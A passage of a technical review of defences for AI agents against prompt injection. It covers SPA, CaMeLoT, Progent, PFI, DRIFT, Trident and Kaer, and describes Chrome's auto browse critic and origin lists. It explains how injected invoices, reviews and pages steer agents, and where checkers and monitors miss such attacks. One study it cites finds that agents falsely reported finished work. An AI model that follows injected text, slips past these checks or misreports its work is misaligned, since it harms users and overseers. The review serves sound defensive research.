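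Their system, SPA, therefore doesn't assume that an agent can trust its own memory. It stores each result in three parts: the value, its labels, and a description. Tuesday's planner sees only the description, which gives the result's format, purpose and meaning. Monday's planner described the purpose and meaning before any tool ran, so the invoice couldn't influence those descriptions. When Tuesday's program retrieves the invoice, its original labels come back with it.

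SPA has its own small planning language and checks the whole plan before running it. As in FIDES, each value has a confidentiality level *C* and an integrity level *I*. Data may flow from a source *s* to a destination *d* only if

C(s) ⊑ C(d) and I(d) ⊑ I(s).

Data may flow only to a destination cleared for its sensitivity, and only from a source at least as trustworthy as the destination requires. As in ACE, actions inside a branch also take on the labels of the condition that selects the branch. If a payment requires trusted inputs, SPA rejects any plan in which an untrusted web page determines whether the payment is made. This would stop branch steering from triggering a payment. If the same rule applied to every click, it would also reject most of NOVA's programs, because they constantly depend on what is on the screen.

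Girrens and Wang tested SPA on a version of AgentDojo that splits each task into two to five successive requests, using GPT-5.4 nano.

| What the planner sees | Flow rules | Tasks completed without attacks | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored values and tool descriptions | Off | 65.9% | 0.6% |
| Descriptions of stored values, and tool descriptions | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Descriptions of stored values, and tool descriptions | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |
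| Descriptions of stored values only | Off | 12.6% | 0.0% |
| Descriptions of stored values only | On | 9.7% | 0.0% |

Hiding the stored values did little harm to performance. With the flow rules off, later plans retrieved an earlier result in 95.4% of the cases where they needed one and it was available. The test provides much less evidence about security. Even with the values visible, only 0.6% of attacks succeeded, because the attacks weren't designed to stay inactive until a later request. Girrens and Wang acknowledge this and call for tests using attacks that are designed to do so.

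The flow rules were far more disruptive, stopping about 45% of the runs, mostly because legitimate tasks, like Tuesday's payment, often use outside information in a sensitive action.

The last two rows of the table show an optional mode that also does not trust tool descriptions. As in ACE, a model invents the tools it needs, and software looks for installed tools that match. The matching failed in about three quarters of the runs, and only about 7% of runs got as far as running a plan, so the zeros in those rows are weak evidence of security.

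### CaMeLoT: checking the order of events

CaMeL's policies check one call at a time, but some rules concern the whole sequence of calls. A company might require its security agent to get approval before disconnecting a computer from the network, and to resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens. A policy that runs when the agent makes a call can't easily enforce the ticket rule, because the agent breaks that rule by not making a call.

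CaMeLoT checks for such problems before the program runs. It converts the program into a diagram of all the states it could pass through, and a model checker, which is software that examines every path through such a diagram, looks for one that breaks a rule. Nikolaou and colleagues write the rules in temporal logic, where AG means "at every point on every path" and AF means "eventually, on every path". The two rules above become

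AG(disconnect ⇒ approval requested)

AG(open ticket ⇒ AF(resolve or escalate)).

If a path breaks a rule, the model checker returns that path, and the planner uses it to revise the program. SPA deliberately has no such revision step, so that nobody can keep adjusting an unsafe plan until it passes. Revising the program in CaMeLoT doesn't expose the planner to outside content, because no tool has run yet. The model checker can confirm that the program requests approval, but not that anyone will grant it.

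CaMeL treats a program as acceptable if no attacker influenced the planner and each call passes its policy. CaMeLoT does not consider this sufficient, because the planner may make mistakes or follow a careless request. In one test, the user told the agent to skip approval because time was short. CaMeL allowed the resulting program, but CaMeLoT blocked it.

In another test, the researchers wrote seven unsafe programs, each breaking a different rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result doesn't show how often planners make such mistakes.

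CaMeLoT can't replace the checks that CaMeL makes during a run. It could fully reproduce 22 of the 28 security policies that CaMeL uses on AgentDojo. Most of the others depend on facts that aren't available in advance, such as who can read a shared file when the program runs. If CaMeLoT can't determine whether a value will be trustworthy, it treats the value as untrusted, which can block a safe program. Both systems got the same 22 AgentDojo tasks wrong, and they made the same decision on 59 of the other 75.

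A program can also follow every security rule and still not do what the user wanted. CaMeLoT can therefore derive extra rules from the user's request, for example that the program must be able to reach a certain action. A model chooses from a fixed set of rule types, and ordinary software turns its choices into formulas. In 85 of 97 AgentDojo tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 identified exactly which state-changing actions, such as sending a message, the task required.

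One example rule from Nikolaou and colleagues forbids any payment whose recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source. If a user asked the agent to pay the bill in an email, CaMeLoT would reject a program that took the payment details directly from the email, and would do so before the agent opened it. A developer could relax the rule for details the user has confirmed, and the planner could then repair the program by adding a confirmation step.

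## When the plan has to change during the task

CaMeLoT's planner can revise its program only until the first tool runs. After that the program is fixed, as in CaMeL, and the task may fail if a tool returns something the planner didn't allow for. In March 2026, Xiang and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, argued that general-purpose agents can't work this way. Their position paper makes the main case against fixing the plan in advance, but it reports no experiments.

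### Two jobs that need a new plan

In their first example, a user asks an agent to "pull last week's sales from the billing API and plot the trend". An API lets one program request data from another. The agent plans to request the invoices from an address that the billing company has retired and replaced. It needs to look up the current documentation, call the new address and adjust the code that interprets the reply. An agent that can't change its plan may repeat the failed call until it gives up, although nobody has attacked it.

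The second example is debugging. A user asks a coding agent to run a program's tests and fix the ones that fail. The agent can plan in advance to run the tests, read the error log and change the code, but it can't know what to change until it has read the log. One failure might come from a loop that stops one item too early, and another from two parts of the program interfering with each other, which could require a much larger rewrite. After each change, the agent has to run the tests again and use the new results to decide its next step.

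When the plan changes, the agent's permissions may have to change too. Suppose a developer asks why a service keeps crashing, and the agent finds that it crashes only on the live system. The evidence is in a log that the original policy didn't let the agent read, and only that log shows which other files the agent needs.

A planner could prepare for some of this with branches, as NOVA's planner does. The billing plan might include the instruction "if the call fails, look up the documentation". Xiang and colleagues accept that this helps with a few foreseeable failures, but nobody can list every bug that a test might reveal. Even in the billing example, the branch would end in a call to an address the planner doesn't have yet.

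Branches in a plan can also weaken security, because they allow the branch steering that NOVA's developers demonstrated with fake cookie notices. *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) adds that a policy broad enough to cover every contingency hardly restricts the agent.

### One action around the loop

Xiang and colleagues describe an agent in terms of a plan and a policy. A step *e* = (*a*, *I*, *O*) consists of an action, its inputs and its outputs, and a plan is a sequence of steps (*e*₁, …, *e*ₜ). A policy π assigns π(*e*) = 1 to each step the agent may take in the current context. A new plan often needs a new policy, because the old one may forbid the new steps.

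Their architecture has four active components. The orchestrator writes the plan and the policy, the approver reviews both, and the executor turns each step into a tool call. These three are usually language models. The fourth, the policy enforcer, can in this design refer difficult cases to a model or a person. The billing request might go through the loop as follows.

1. The orchestrator plans a call to the old address and writes a policy that permits it.
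2. The approver checks that the plan and the policy suit the user's request.
3. The executor writes the call.
4. The policy enforcer checks the call against the policy and allows it.
5. The billing service returns an error. If the enforcer had blocked the call, the executor would have received the refusal instead.
6. The executor reports the error to the orchestrator, which looks up the new address and proposes a new plan and policy.
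7. The approver accepts or rejects the changes, and the loop continues.

An attacker can use the feedback in step 6, which CaMeL leaves out. The page that gives the new address might be genuine, or a stranger might have written it. Either way, the orchestrator proposes to replace one address with another. The system has to tell these cases apart, but checking the form of the proposal can't show whether the new address serves the user's task or adds a dangerous source of data.

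### A model that judges only the proposed change

Xiang and colleagues would use ordinary software wherever a rule is enough, for example to stop an agent from writing outside its own folder. They compare the remaining decisions to telling cats from dogs in photographs, which nobody can do with handwritten rules about pixels, and would leave them to a language model. The model would receive a structured record of the task and the proposed change, but not the web page or the error log, and would decide only whether the task justifies the change.

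They accept that such a system can't offer a complete guarantee. They aim to make simple attacks fail and other attacks difficult, much as a competent human assistant might fall for a good phishing email but wouldn't obey an order in an unrelated social media post.

An attacker could still get some text to the judge, because the proposed change has to include the new address, which the attacker may have chosen. Willison's objection to 30-character method names applies here too. Without the documentation, the judge may also have little basis for telling the billing company's address from a convincing imitation. A fixed rule that the new address must belong to the same company would probably work better here, but it's hard to think of a similar rule for a change to a program's code.

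The paper makes two more specific proposals. The first separates recognising an instruction from deciding whether to follow it. A model would list every instruction it is about to follow, and software would trace each one to its source by matching the words. The system could then reject all instructions from outside content, or ask the user about each one.

To interrupt the user less often, the agent could predict, before opening a source, whether it should contain instructions. For example, it would expect them in an installation guide but not in a restaurant review. The judge would then assess any remaining instruction as a proposed addition to a structured list of tasks.

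Xiang and colleagues expect training a model to report its intentions to be easier, and to reduce its usefulness less, than training it to ignore every malicious instruction. An attacker might tell the model not to report an instruction. Xiang and colleagues reply that the system can trace that instruction too, if the model reports it. The defence therefore depends on the model reporting honestly after it has read the attacker's text. Tracing may also fail when the model rewords an instruction, as PACT's developers found with rewritten arguments.

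In the second proposal, a model writes a small program to check a tool's result. If the user wants a company's fourth-quarter revenue, the program might accept only a number from the revenue column of the right table and ignore the rest of the page. This would keep an injected paragraph away from the agent, but not a false number in the right cell. The model would also have to write the program without reading the page, because the page could otherwise influence what the program accepts.

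Xiang and colleagues did not test either proposal, the judge or the complete architecture. The first proposal builds on earlier research by several of them into which instructions a model intends to follow. There is more evidence on three existing defences they criticise, each of which lets outside content affect a running task in a different way.

### How Progent, PFI and DRIFT handle feedback

| Defence | Who reads untrusted text | How the agent gets to do something new | What the tests assumed about the user |
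|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | The agent, and a model that updates the policy | Software applies stricter rules automatically and requires approval for looser ones | Approves every looser rule |
| PFI | A separate agent with few privileges | The user approves showing the text to the main agent | Could stop any attack that triggers a warning |
| DRIFT | A filtering model, then the agent | Reading is free, and a model judges other unplanned calls | Refuses every call that the model refers to them |

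Progent checks every tool call against rules that one model writes from the user's request and a second model can update during the task. Xiang and colleagues object that the second model reads raw tool results, so an attacker could use those results to make it loosen the rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises the same concern.

The current version of *Progent* (2025) answers much of this objection. A model first decides whether a tool call might require new rules, without seeing the result. If so, a model that does see the result drafts them. A solver, which is software that can check a logical statement for all possible values, then compares the calls allowed by the old policy *P* and the new policy *P′*. The new rules take effect automatically only if

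A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

where A(P) is the set of calls that *P* allows. Anything else counts as an expansion and needs approval, which was the case for 6% of updates.

An attacker therefore can't loosen the rules unnoticed, but the solver doesn't check whether stricter rules are the right ones. If the first policy allowed the bill-paying agent to pay anyone, a false invoice could get it narrowed to the attacker's account. If the first policy allowed no payee, the user would have to approve an account number they probably couldn't verify.

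With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%. Every policy expansion in that test was approved automatically to simulate a careless user, so the approval requirement doesn't explain the low rate. Without updates, the initial policy reduced attack success to 2.5%. When a careful person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded.

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes PFI, a system that hides untrusted text from the main agent behind placeholders, as in the dual LLM pattern. If the main agent needs to follow instructions in the text, such as an installation guide, it can request the text. PFI then shows the user the text and its source, and releases the text only if the user approves. PFI also warns the user when a placeholder is about to go into a sensitive tool call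 or the final answer.

No attack succeeded against PFI in Kim and colleagues' tests, but they counted any attack that triggered a warning as failed, because the user could have stopped it. PFI gave an average of 1.49 warnings per AgentDojo task, compared with 4.11 for an agent that asked about every call. With GPT-4o, PFI completed 62% of tasks without an attack succeeding. The undefended agent did so in 12%, though it completed 81% if successful attacks are not counted against it.

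Xiang and colleagues say that hiding text makes an agent less useful, partly because models handle placeholders badly. PFI's results support this. In a sample of 108 tasks that the undefended agent completed and PFI didn't, 76% failed because PFI's agent misused placeholders or wrote bad questions about the hidden text. They also object that some tasks need the hidden information. PFI can supply it, but only by giving the main agent the raw text and relying on the user's judgement.

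*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a planned sequence of tool calls and a checklist for their arguments. It allows the agent to make calls outside the plan if they only read something. If a call outside the plan would change data or contact someone, a model judges whether it fits the user's intent and, if it does, adds it to the plan. Another model examines each tool result and removes instructions that conflict with the user's request before the agent sees them.

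Li and colleagues added these parts one at a time to an agent running on GPT-4o-mini. The figures are percentages on AgentDojo.

| Agent | Utility without attacks | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.6 | 48.3 | 30.7 |
| Fixed plan and checklist | 43.2 | 36.2 | 2.1 |
| Plan can change | 58.5 | 45.8 | 5.4 |
| Plan can change, results filtered | 57.3 | 50.9 | 1.4 |

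Letting the plan change recovered about three quarters of the utility lost under the fixed plan, but it more than doubled attack success. The filter then reduced attack success to below the fixed plan's level.

The filter is itself a language model that reads the attacker's text. Attacks adapted to mislead it raised the overall attack success rate to only about 2%, but Xiang and colleagues think stronger attacks could still steer the agent. Letting the agent read freely is also risky because a request for a web page can carry private data in its address, as EchoLeak showed.

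### Six tasks out of 97

Defences built on fixed plans do reasonably well in published tests despite the limits of such plans, and Xiang and colleagues attribute this to the benchmarks. Citing *AgentDyn* (2026), they report that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require replanning or a policy update. An agent that never changed its plan could in principle complete the other 91, or 94%. A high utility score on AgentDojo is therefore almost no evidence that a defence can handle a retired address or a debugging session.

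The number of tasks that require a change of plan depends on the definition. The FIDES team's published percentages imply that the right actions depend on the data in about 20 of the 97 tasks. A program with branches can handle some of these without replanning, which may explain why the counts differ.

In DRIFT's results, a fixed plan lowered utility by 20 percentage points, but six tasks that no fixed plan could complete would account for only about 6 of those points. Much of the loss must therefore have come from plans that were wrong or too strict. The model was small and is now old, and a better planner would probably lose less. On AgentDojo, replanning may mostly serve to correct bad plans.

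*AgentDyn* is a benchmark in which every task is supposed to require planning during the run. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), it has 60 user tasks about software projects, shopping and daily life, and 560 pairs of task and attack. CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any model tested, and no attack on it succeeded. Li and colleagues found that every defence they tried did poorly. Those that only changed the prompt let more than 35% of attacks succeed, while most of the others blocked too much legitimate work.

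CaMeL's score of zero confirms that a fixed plan can fail completely on such tasks. The benchmark was designed to include only these tasks, so the score doesn't show how often users ask for them. The evidence also comes from overlapping groups, since Chaowei Xiao co-wrote the NVIDIA paper, *DRIFT* and *AgentDyn*.

### Replanning without a judge

Two systems from November 2026 let outside content change the plan without asking a model to judge each change. In *Trident* (2026), the planner learns about untrusted text mainly through answers chosen from a fixed set, and each answer uses up part of a budget. The cost of an answer is the number of bits it can carry, calculated as for the typed answers in FIDES. A second budget covers replies that reveal only whether an action succeeded. If the two budgets are β and σ bits, then for a given request, the same random choices and the same decisions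 by the user, all possible attacks together can produce at most

2^(β+σ)

different sequences of visible actions. The developers proved this limit and checked the proof by computer.

In one example, a manager forwards a caterer's email and the user asks the agent to deal with it. Asking whether the email contains an invoice and which of three known suppliers sent it uses about 2.6 bits of the planner's budget, because the two questions have six possible pairs of answers. FIDES would let the planner keep asking such questions indefinitely, whereas *Trident* stops it when the budget runs out.

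*Trident* also defines the new permission in advance. Before the agent reads the email, the policy allows one payment of up to $5,000 to any account in the company's supplier records. The email can influence which of the three suppliers is paid and how much, up to the limit, but it can't add a new account. If the planner proposes a call that the task's policy doesn't cover, the software handles it without letting a model decide whether to extend the policy. It refuses any call that breaks the administrator's fixed rules. Otherwise, if any of the call's inputs are untrusted, it asks the user whether to allow the call.

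On a new benchmark of 45 tasks that depend on untrusted content, *Trident* completed 54% to 74% under attack, depending on the model. No tested attack succeeded when a person reviewed the calls that needed approval. The budgets in these tests were too large to run out, so the percentages don't show how much work an agent could do with a tight budget.

Kaer protects replanning in a system of several agents, some of which may be malicious. An agent that fails has to choose the reason from a fixed list, and the planner sees only that reason. The planner can then repair the plan using a fixed set of operations, and software checks the result against the original policies. PFI had proposed a similar approach, in which the quarantined side could return predefined error messages.

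Mallick and colleagues tested Kaer on their own benchmark with two versions of GPT-5.6. Kaer blocked 92.3% and 88.0% of attacks, compared with 69.8% and 80.4% for an earlier defence called ControlValve, and completed more tasks than ControlValve when there was no attack. In most of the successful attacks, an agent reported that it had done its work but returned false output, which the failure list can't prevent.

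Either design might help with the billing request if the replacement address were already on a trusted list. Debugging is harder because an error log contains details that no short list of answers can cover. Jacob and colleagues' bug-fixing agent completed fewer tasks for this reason. The case for a model that can judge unexpected changes remains strong for this kind of work, though it is untested.

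### What only a person can decide

Xiang and colleagues think that even a perfect model would need a person for two kinds of decision. The first concerns what the user meant. If someone asks for a summary of all "urgent" emails, that could mean emails with a deadline in the next 24 hours or emails with a particular label.

The second concerns whether an action that helps with the task is also acceptable. Suppose a developer asks an agent to investigate a bug report and propose a fix. The report includes steps for reproducing the bug, one of which downloads and runs a stranger's program. Running it may be the obvious way to investigate, but the program could steal passwords or alter the code. The developer or the company has to decide whether to take that risk.

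*Trident* similarly argues that with a request such as "Do what Jane's email says", no policy can always distinguish what the user wanted from what an attacker added, because the user has specified only where to look.

The NVIDIA architecture therefore lets both the approver and the policy enforcer refer decisions to a person. To limit interruptions, Xiang and colleagues suggest learning a user's preferences over time, as a new assistant would, and asking more questions at the start of a task. An early question could settle what "urgent" means. Early questions would help less with the bug report, because nobody knows about the download until the agent opens the report. Xiang and colleagues also acknowledge that human developers sometimes follow such steps without checking them, so asking a person doesn't ensure a safe decision.

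## A separate checker in a released product: Chrome's browsing agent

Xiang and colleagues proposed a model that judges an agent's actions without reading the outside content, but they didn't test it. Google had announced a similar check for its Chrome browser three months earlier and has since released it. Parker (2025) explains the design on behalf of Chrome's security team in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*.

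The agent, called auto browse, runs on Google's Gemini model. It can compare products, fill in forms and book travel in the user's own browser, where the user may be logged in to email and a bank. Google released it in late January 2026, according to *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026). In April, Google opened it to some business users in the United States. By October, paying subscribers in India could use it on computers and Android phones, according to *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?* (Kanchwala, 2026).

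Parker calls Chrome's planner "inherently vulnerable" to prompt injection because it reads web pages. Google trains the model on known attacks and instructs it to give the user's words priority over the page's text. Google assumes that these measures will sometimes fail, so its other protections address the actions a compromised planner might attempt.

### What the reviewing model sees

Google calls its second model the User Alignment Critic. Each time the planner proposes an action, the critic checks whether the action serves the user's stated goal, and Chrome carries it out only if the critic approves. If the critic rejects the action, it sends feedback to the planner, which can propose a different action. After repeated rejections, the planner can return control to the user.

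The critic receives "only metadata about the proposed action". Google hasn't published a list of what this includes, though the critic must at least receive the user's goal and the type of action proposed. Parker adds that it doesn't receive "unfiltered untrustworthy web content", so some page text may still reach it after filtering. The Hacker News (2025) described the restriction more strongly, saying that the critic receives no untrustworthy web content.

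The critic does not read the page, so an attacker has to make the planner propose an action that looks reasonable to it without the injection in its input. If the critic did read the page, an injection that misled the planner might mislead the critic too, especially since Google built both with Gemini.

Parker claims that nobody can poison the critic "directly from the web". An attacker may still be able to influence it indirectly, because the planner reads the page before making its proposal. If the metadata includes a web address or the text that the agent is about to type, the attacker may have chosen some of those words. Willison's objection to 30-character method names would then apply here too.

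Withholding the page also limits what the critic can judge. It can tell that adding a T-shirt to a cart fits a request for a T-shirt, but it can't check whether that shirt was the cheapest or whether a false review influenced the choice. It should therefore be better at catching manipulation that changes the agent's action than manipulation that changes a detail within the action, such as which shirt to add.

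Parker credits the dual LLM pattern and CaMeL as partial inspirations. Both hide untrusted text from the planner, but Chrome shows it to the planner and hides it from the checker. Chrome's agent can therefore respond to whatever it finds on a page, which NOVA's planner can't do. However, Chrome lacks CaMeL's protection of the plan, so an injection can change the plan if the checker doesn't detect it.

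### Which websites the agent may use

Browsers separate websites by origin. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, define the origin of a web page *w* as

o(w) = (scheme, host, port).

An origin is a combination of scheme, host and port number, such as "https", "www.example.com" and 443. Under the same-origin policy, which browsers have had since 1995, a script on one origin can't read data from another. A hostile page in one tab therefore can't read a bank statement in the next, but an agent that can use both tabs could transfer the data between them.

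Google limits the agent with two lists of origins for each session, which it calls Agent Origin Sets. The agent may read content from origins on the read-only list, and may read, click and type on pages from origins on the read-writable list. If a page contains an advertisement from an unlisted origin, Chrome doesn't show the advertisement to the model.

The planner can propose a new origin, but a separate gating function that isn't exposed to untrusted content decides whether that origin is relevant to the task. A version of the critic makes this decision when the planner proposes opening a new site or a page would send the agent to one. Ordinary software also blocks any address the model writes unless it is known and public, because an invented address could carry private data to an outsider, as in EchoLeak. Users can share other open pages with the agent, and company administrators can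 allow or block particular sites through policies listed in Google's *Gemini in Chrome*.

The browser can enforce a list exactly, but a model helps decide what goes on it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner object that Google hasn't explained how it determines relevance or how well that decision withstands hostile input.

The first version was also simpler than the full design, because it tracked only the read-writable list. In tests in January and February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Gemini in Chrome read embedded content from other origins, as expected without a read-only list. In August, Berschadski (2026) wrote in *Future Mode Part 2* that Chrome limits the agent to relevant origins, but didn't announce a read-only list. The code of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, has a setting for checking new origins with a server, another for asking the user instead, and a third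 that only records the server's answer. Their existence doesn't show which ones Google has turned on for users.

Both lists work by origin, which doesn't identify who wrote a text. A shop's prices and its customers' reviews usually have the same origin, so an agent allowed to read the prices may also read the reviews. The lists also let data from any permitted site go to any site where the agent may type. Parker's example is an agent that collects ingredients on one site and fills a shopping cart on another. A deceived agent could use the same permissions to move private data between two sites that a task needs.

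Wang and colleagues propose a stricter rule. Their system, SOPGuard, labels data with its origin and, much like FIDES, carries the label over to anything the model writes from that data. If the agent tries to enter the data on a page with a different origin, SOPGuard asks the user first. In tests on BrowserOS, an open-source browser with an agent, it reduced unauthorised transfers to zero and added 2% to 6% to the running time, without significantly changing how many tasks the agent completed. Transfers the user approved didn't count as unauthorised, which partly explains the zero. SOPGuard would also ask the user about the ingredients, which Google's lists would allow.

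Chrome's agent can also use tools that aren't web pages. Parker divides calls to these tools into reading and writing and applies similar checks. These tools raise the problem that ACE addresses. For example, WebMCP lets websites offer tools to agents. Montti (2026) reports in *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns* that Chrome, in its WebMCP guidance, warns that attackers can manipulate agents through tools the agents trust.

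### When the user must confirm

According to Parker, the agent needs the user's confirmation before it opens certain sensitive sites, such as banking or medical records sites. Ordinary software checks each site against a fixed list. The agent also needs permission to sign in with Google Password Manager, and the model doesn't receive the password. Before a purchase, a payment or a message, the agent "will try to pause" and either ask for permission or have the user complete the step.

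Google has since added to these checks. Its help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* instructs the user to review a plan and click "Start Task" before the agent begins. An earlier version of Google's instructions had no such step. The agent is also meant to ask before submitting forms, changing the user's data or scheduling events. The user may have to take over to finish a financial transaction, accept terms of service or create an account.

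Reviewing the plan lets the user correct a misunderstanding, but Google doesn't claim that the agent is limited to the plan's steps. The user also approves the plan before the agent has read most of the pages it will use.

Google's accounts differ on how reliably the agent asks for the later confirmations. Berschadski writes that Chrome requires explicit human approval before any high-stakes action, but the help page lists "completing a purchase or ordering something without your permission" among the agent's possible mistakes. The help page is the safer account for a developer or company to rely on, because an agent that has to recognise sensitive steps can miss one.

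### Buying a T-shirt

Parker illustrates the checks with a shopping task. Suppose a user asks for a plain blue T-shirt under $30, and a stranger has hidden an injection in a review on the shop's website.

1. The user reads the plan and starts the task.
2. The planner proposes a clothing shop. The gating function finds it relevant and lets the agent read and click there.
3. The planner reads the product page, including the review. A classifier checks the page for injections at the same time, and can block actions based on content it flags.
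4. The planner proposes adding a shirt to the cart. The critic compares this action with the request and approves it.
5. At the payment page, the agent stops and asks the user to complete the purchase.

If the classifier misses the injection, the damage depends on what the attacker tries to do. An attempt to open the user's email would have to pass both the gating function and the critic, and both should block it as irrelevant to buying a shirt. An attempt to post the user's home address in a public review on the shop's website is more dangerous, because the agent is already allowed to type there and the website limits wouldn't help. The critic or the confirmation before submitting a form would have to stop it.

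The review could also steer the planner towards a $29 shirt when a better one costs $15. The website and the action would both be right, so every automatic check might pass. The user would see the price on the payment page but might not know about the cheaper shirt. A false account number on an emailed bill could pass the checks in the same way.

### Who is trusted with what

| Part | Exposure to web pages | What it controls | What has to go right |
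|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Reads them | Proposes actions and new sites | Google assumes that injections may deceive it |
| User Alignment Critic | Receives metadata about the action | Approves or rejects each action | It must recognise actions that don't serve the goal |
| Website limits | The gating function doesn't see untrusted content | Where the agent may read, click and type | Only relevant sites get onto the lists, and Chrome enforces them |
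| User | Can watch the agent work | Starts and stops the task, and confirms or completes sensitive steps | The user must notice mistakes and judge requests correctly |

These parts don't fail independently, because the planner and the critic are both built with Gemini, and a version of the critic also helps decide which sites the agent may open. A flaw in how these models judge relevance could weaken both the critic's check and the site restrictions.

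Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ* states that page content is expected to influence AI output, and that a page controlling this output is not a security flaw unless it harms the user. An injection that causes unintended actions or leaks information may count as a security flaw. Chrome's threat model treats user input as trusted, so it excludes attacks that trick someone into pasting a hostile prompt.

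Google also warns on its help page that the safeguards "do not guarantee protection against all risks", and holds the user responsible for what the agent does, including unexpected purchases. It calls monitoring the most important protection. Roesner and Kohlbrenner doubt that monitoring will work, because earlier research found that people often miss warnings and become less careful after seeing many.

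### Tests, bounties and disclosed flaws

Google tests the agent with automated attacks. Security researchers write a first set, language models produce variations, and engineers measure the attack success rate after each change to the system. Google hasn't published this rate or any other figures on how well the defences work, so outsiders can't tell how many attacks the critic stops or how often it rejects legitimate actions. No published test supports Berschadski's statement that the critic "vetoes the action instantly" when someone tries to hijack the agent with an injection.

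In an independent test by Roesner and Kohlbrenner, Chrome's agent refused to follow a simple instruction on a test page, but they didn't try to develop stronger attacks. They showed that ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, could carry data from one origin to another. Chrome met the conditions for similar data theft, but they had no working injection for it. They also found that Gemini shared chat history across tabs, so false information from one site might affect a later answer about another, even without an injection.

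The researchers reported their findings to Google more than 60 days before publication, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe Google's response as thoughtful. They advise users to be cautious with such browsers, and their paper recommends avoiding the browsers altogether for now. The consultancy Gartner had told companies in December 2025 to block them.

Google offers up to $20,000 to anyone who demonstrates a breach of the agent's security boundaries. The Hacker News lists three kinds of injection that qualify:

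- those that cause harmful actions without confirmation
- those that steal sensitive data without giving the user an effective chance to refuse
- those that bypass a protection that should have stopped the attack

The maximum reward was unchanged in August 2026, although Google had cut many of its standard rewards for Chrome flaws that year. By comparison, SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports a maximum of $250,000 for a complete chain of exploits against Chrome.

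Researchers at the security company Zenity presented attacks on five browser agents, including Gemini in Chrome, at the Black Hat conference on August 5, 2026. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that attackers could steal information, take over accounts and control a user's device, but it describes the products as a group, so these effects may not all apply to Chrome. Bargury (2026) criticises Gemini in *PleaseFix*, a talk summary, for having unrestricted access to "localhost", the services running on the user's own computer. He regards this as a design choice and argues that these browsers rely mainly on safety training. Google's architecture is meant to avoid that dependence, but it's hard to know how far it succeeds without test results.

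Other flaws involved browser extensions, small programs that users add to Chrome. Security MEA's *Vulnerability in Chrome Allowed Extensions to Hijack New Gemini Panel* describes CVE-2026-0628, which could have let a malicious extension use the camera and microphone, take screenshots and read local files. Google fixed it in early January 2026. In September, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that extensions could also manipulate agents in Chrome and several other browsers. Isolating the critic from web pages helps little if an attacker can take over the browser panel where the user and the agent communicate.

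## What separation can be proved to guarantee

Testing an agent such as Chrome's covers only the attacks that someone tried, but a proof can cover every attack within a stated threat model. In November 2026, Brijesh Dongol, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, published PlanTERS (Plan-Then-Execute Relative Security), a mathematical framework for proving whether an injection can make an agent leak data.

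PlanTERS applies to agents that fix a complete plan before they read anything untrusted. Ordinary software runs the plan, and a policy enforcer checks every tool call and every attempt to read untrusted content. Dongol pessimistically assumes that the attacker decides which texts the language model obeys and when, and that the tool calls the model then makes can include any private data the agent holds.

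### Counting only the leaks an injection adds

Non-interference, the strict property that the FIDES team rejected, requires that nothing an outsider sees depend on private data. Suppose Alice authorises her agent to send her calendar to anyone who emails to request a meeting. The agent would violate non-interference even without an attack, because its replies are supposed to contain her calendar. A developer could write a policy that lists what the agent may disclose, but each task would need its own policy.

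Dongol compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and policy enforcer but never obeys untrusted content. The real agent is secure relative to the reference agent if every leak it has also exists in the reference agent.

In the first example, an attacker's email contains an injection that makes the agent send the calendar, even though the email isn't a meeting request. The agent passes the test because the attacker could have obtained the same calendar from the reference agent by requesting a meeting. In the second example, the agent also has access to a private reset code, and an injection makes it include the code in its reply. The agent fails because no email could make the reference agent reveal the code.

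In both cases, the model obeyed an injection and did something Alice hadn't authorised. Other definitions would treat the first case more strictly. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) holds that the same action can be legitimate or a violation depending on who authorised it and why, so the injected calendar reply would probably count as a violation. Unlike relative security, that standard requires someone to work out which input caused each action.

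The idea comes from research on processors. To save time, a processor may guess which instructions come next and run them early. Attacks such as Spectre recover private data from the traces this leaves. *Relative Security* (Derrick, Dongol and colleagues, 2025) compares a processor that guesses with one that doesn't, and counts only the leaks that guessing adds.

Formally, a leak consists of two runs, r₁ and r₂, in which the attacker does the same things but sees something different:

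Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) and Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂).

Act(r) is the untrusted content that the attacker supplies in run r, and Obs(r) is what the attacker sees. If two runs of the real agent have the same Act but different Obs, the difference reveals something about the user's secrets. For every such pair, relative security requires two runs of the reference agent, with the same secrets as the real runs, that also have the same Act but different Obs. The attacker input in the reference runs can differ from the input the real agent received, so a genuine meeting request can match an injected one.

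This freedom makes the definition too lenient in some cases. Suppose an agent's task is to tell anyone who emails a guess whether it matches a four-digit code. An attacker can tell any two codes apart by guessing one of them, so the reference agent already has a leak for every pair. The real agent therefore meets the definition even when an injection makes it send the whole code, although guessing could have taken up to 9,999 emails. Dongol also defines a stricter version, called uniform relative security, in which the reference agent's input can't depend on the secrets, and the real agent fails that version.

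Relative security also doesn't show that the plan itself is safe. If a plan sends Alice's calendar to everyone, the reference agent does so too. However, a developer can work out, without considering injections, the most the reference agent could disclose. Dongol proves that the same limit applies to any relatively secure agent with that plan.

### The fence theorem

In another example, Alice asks an agent to summarise an email. The agent can also open web pages, though this task doesn't need them.

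1. The agent looks up Alice's private account number.
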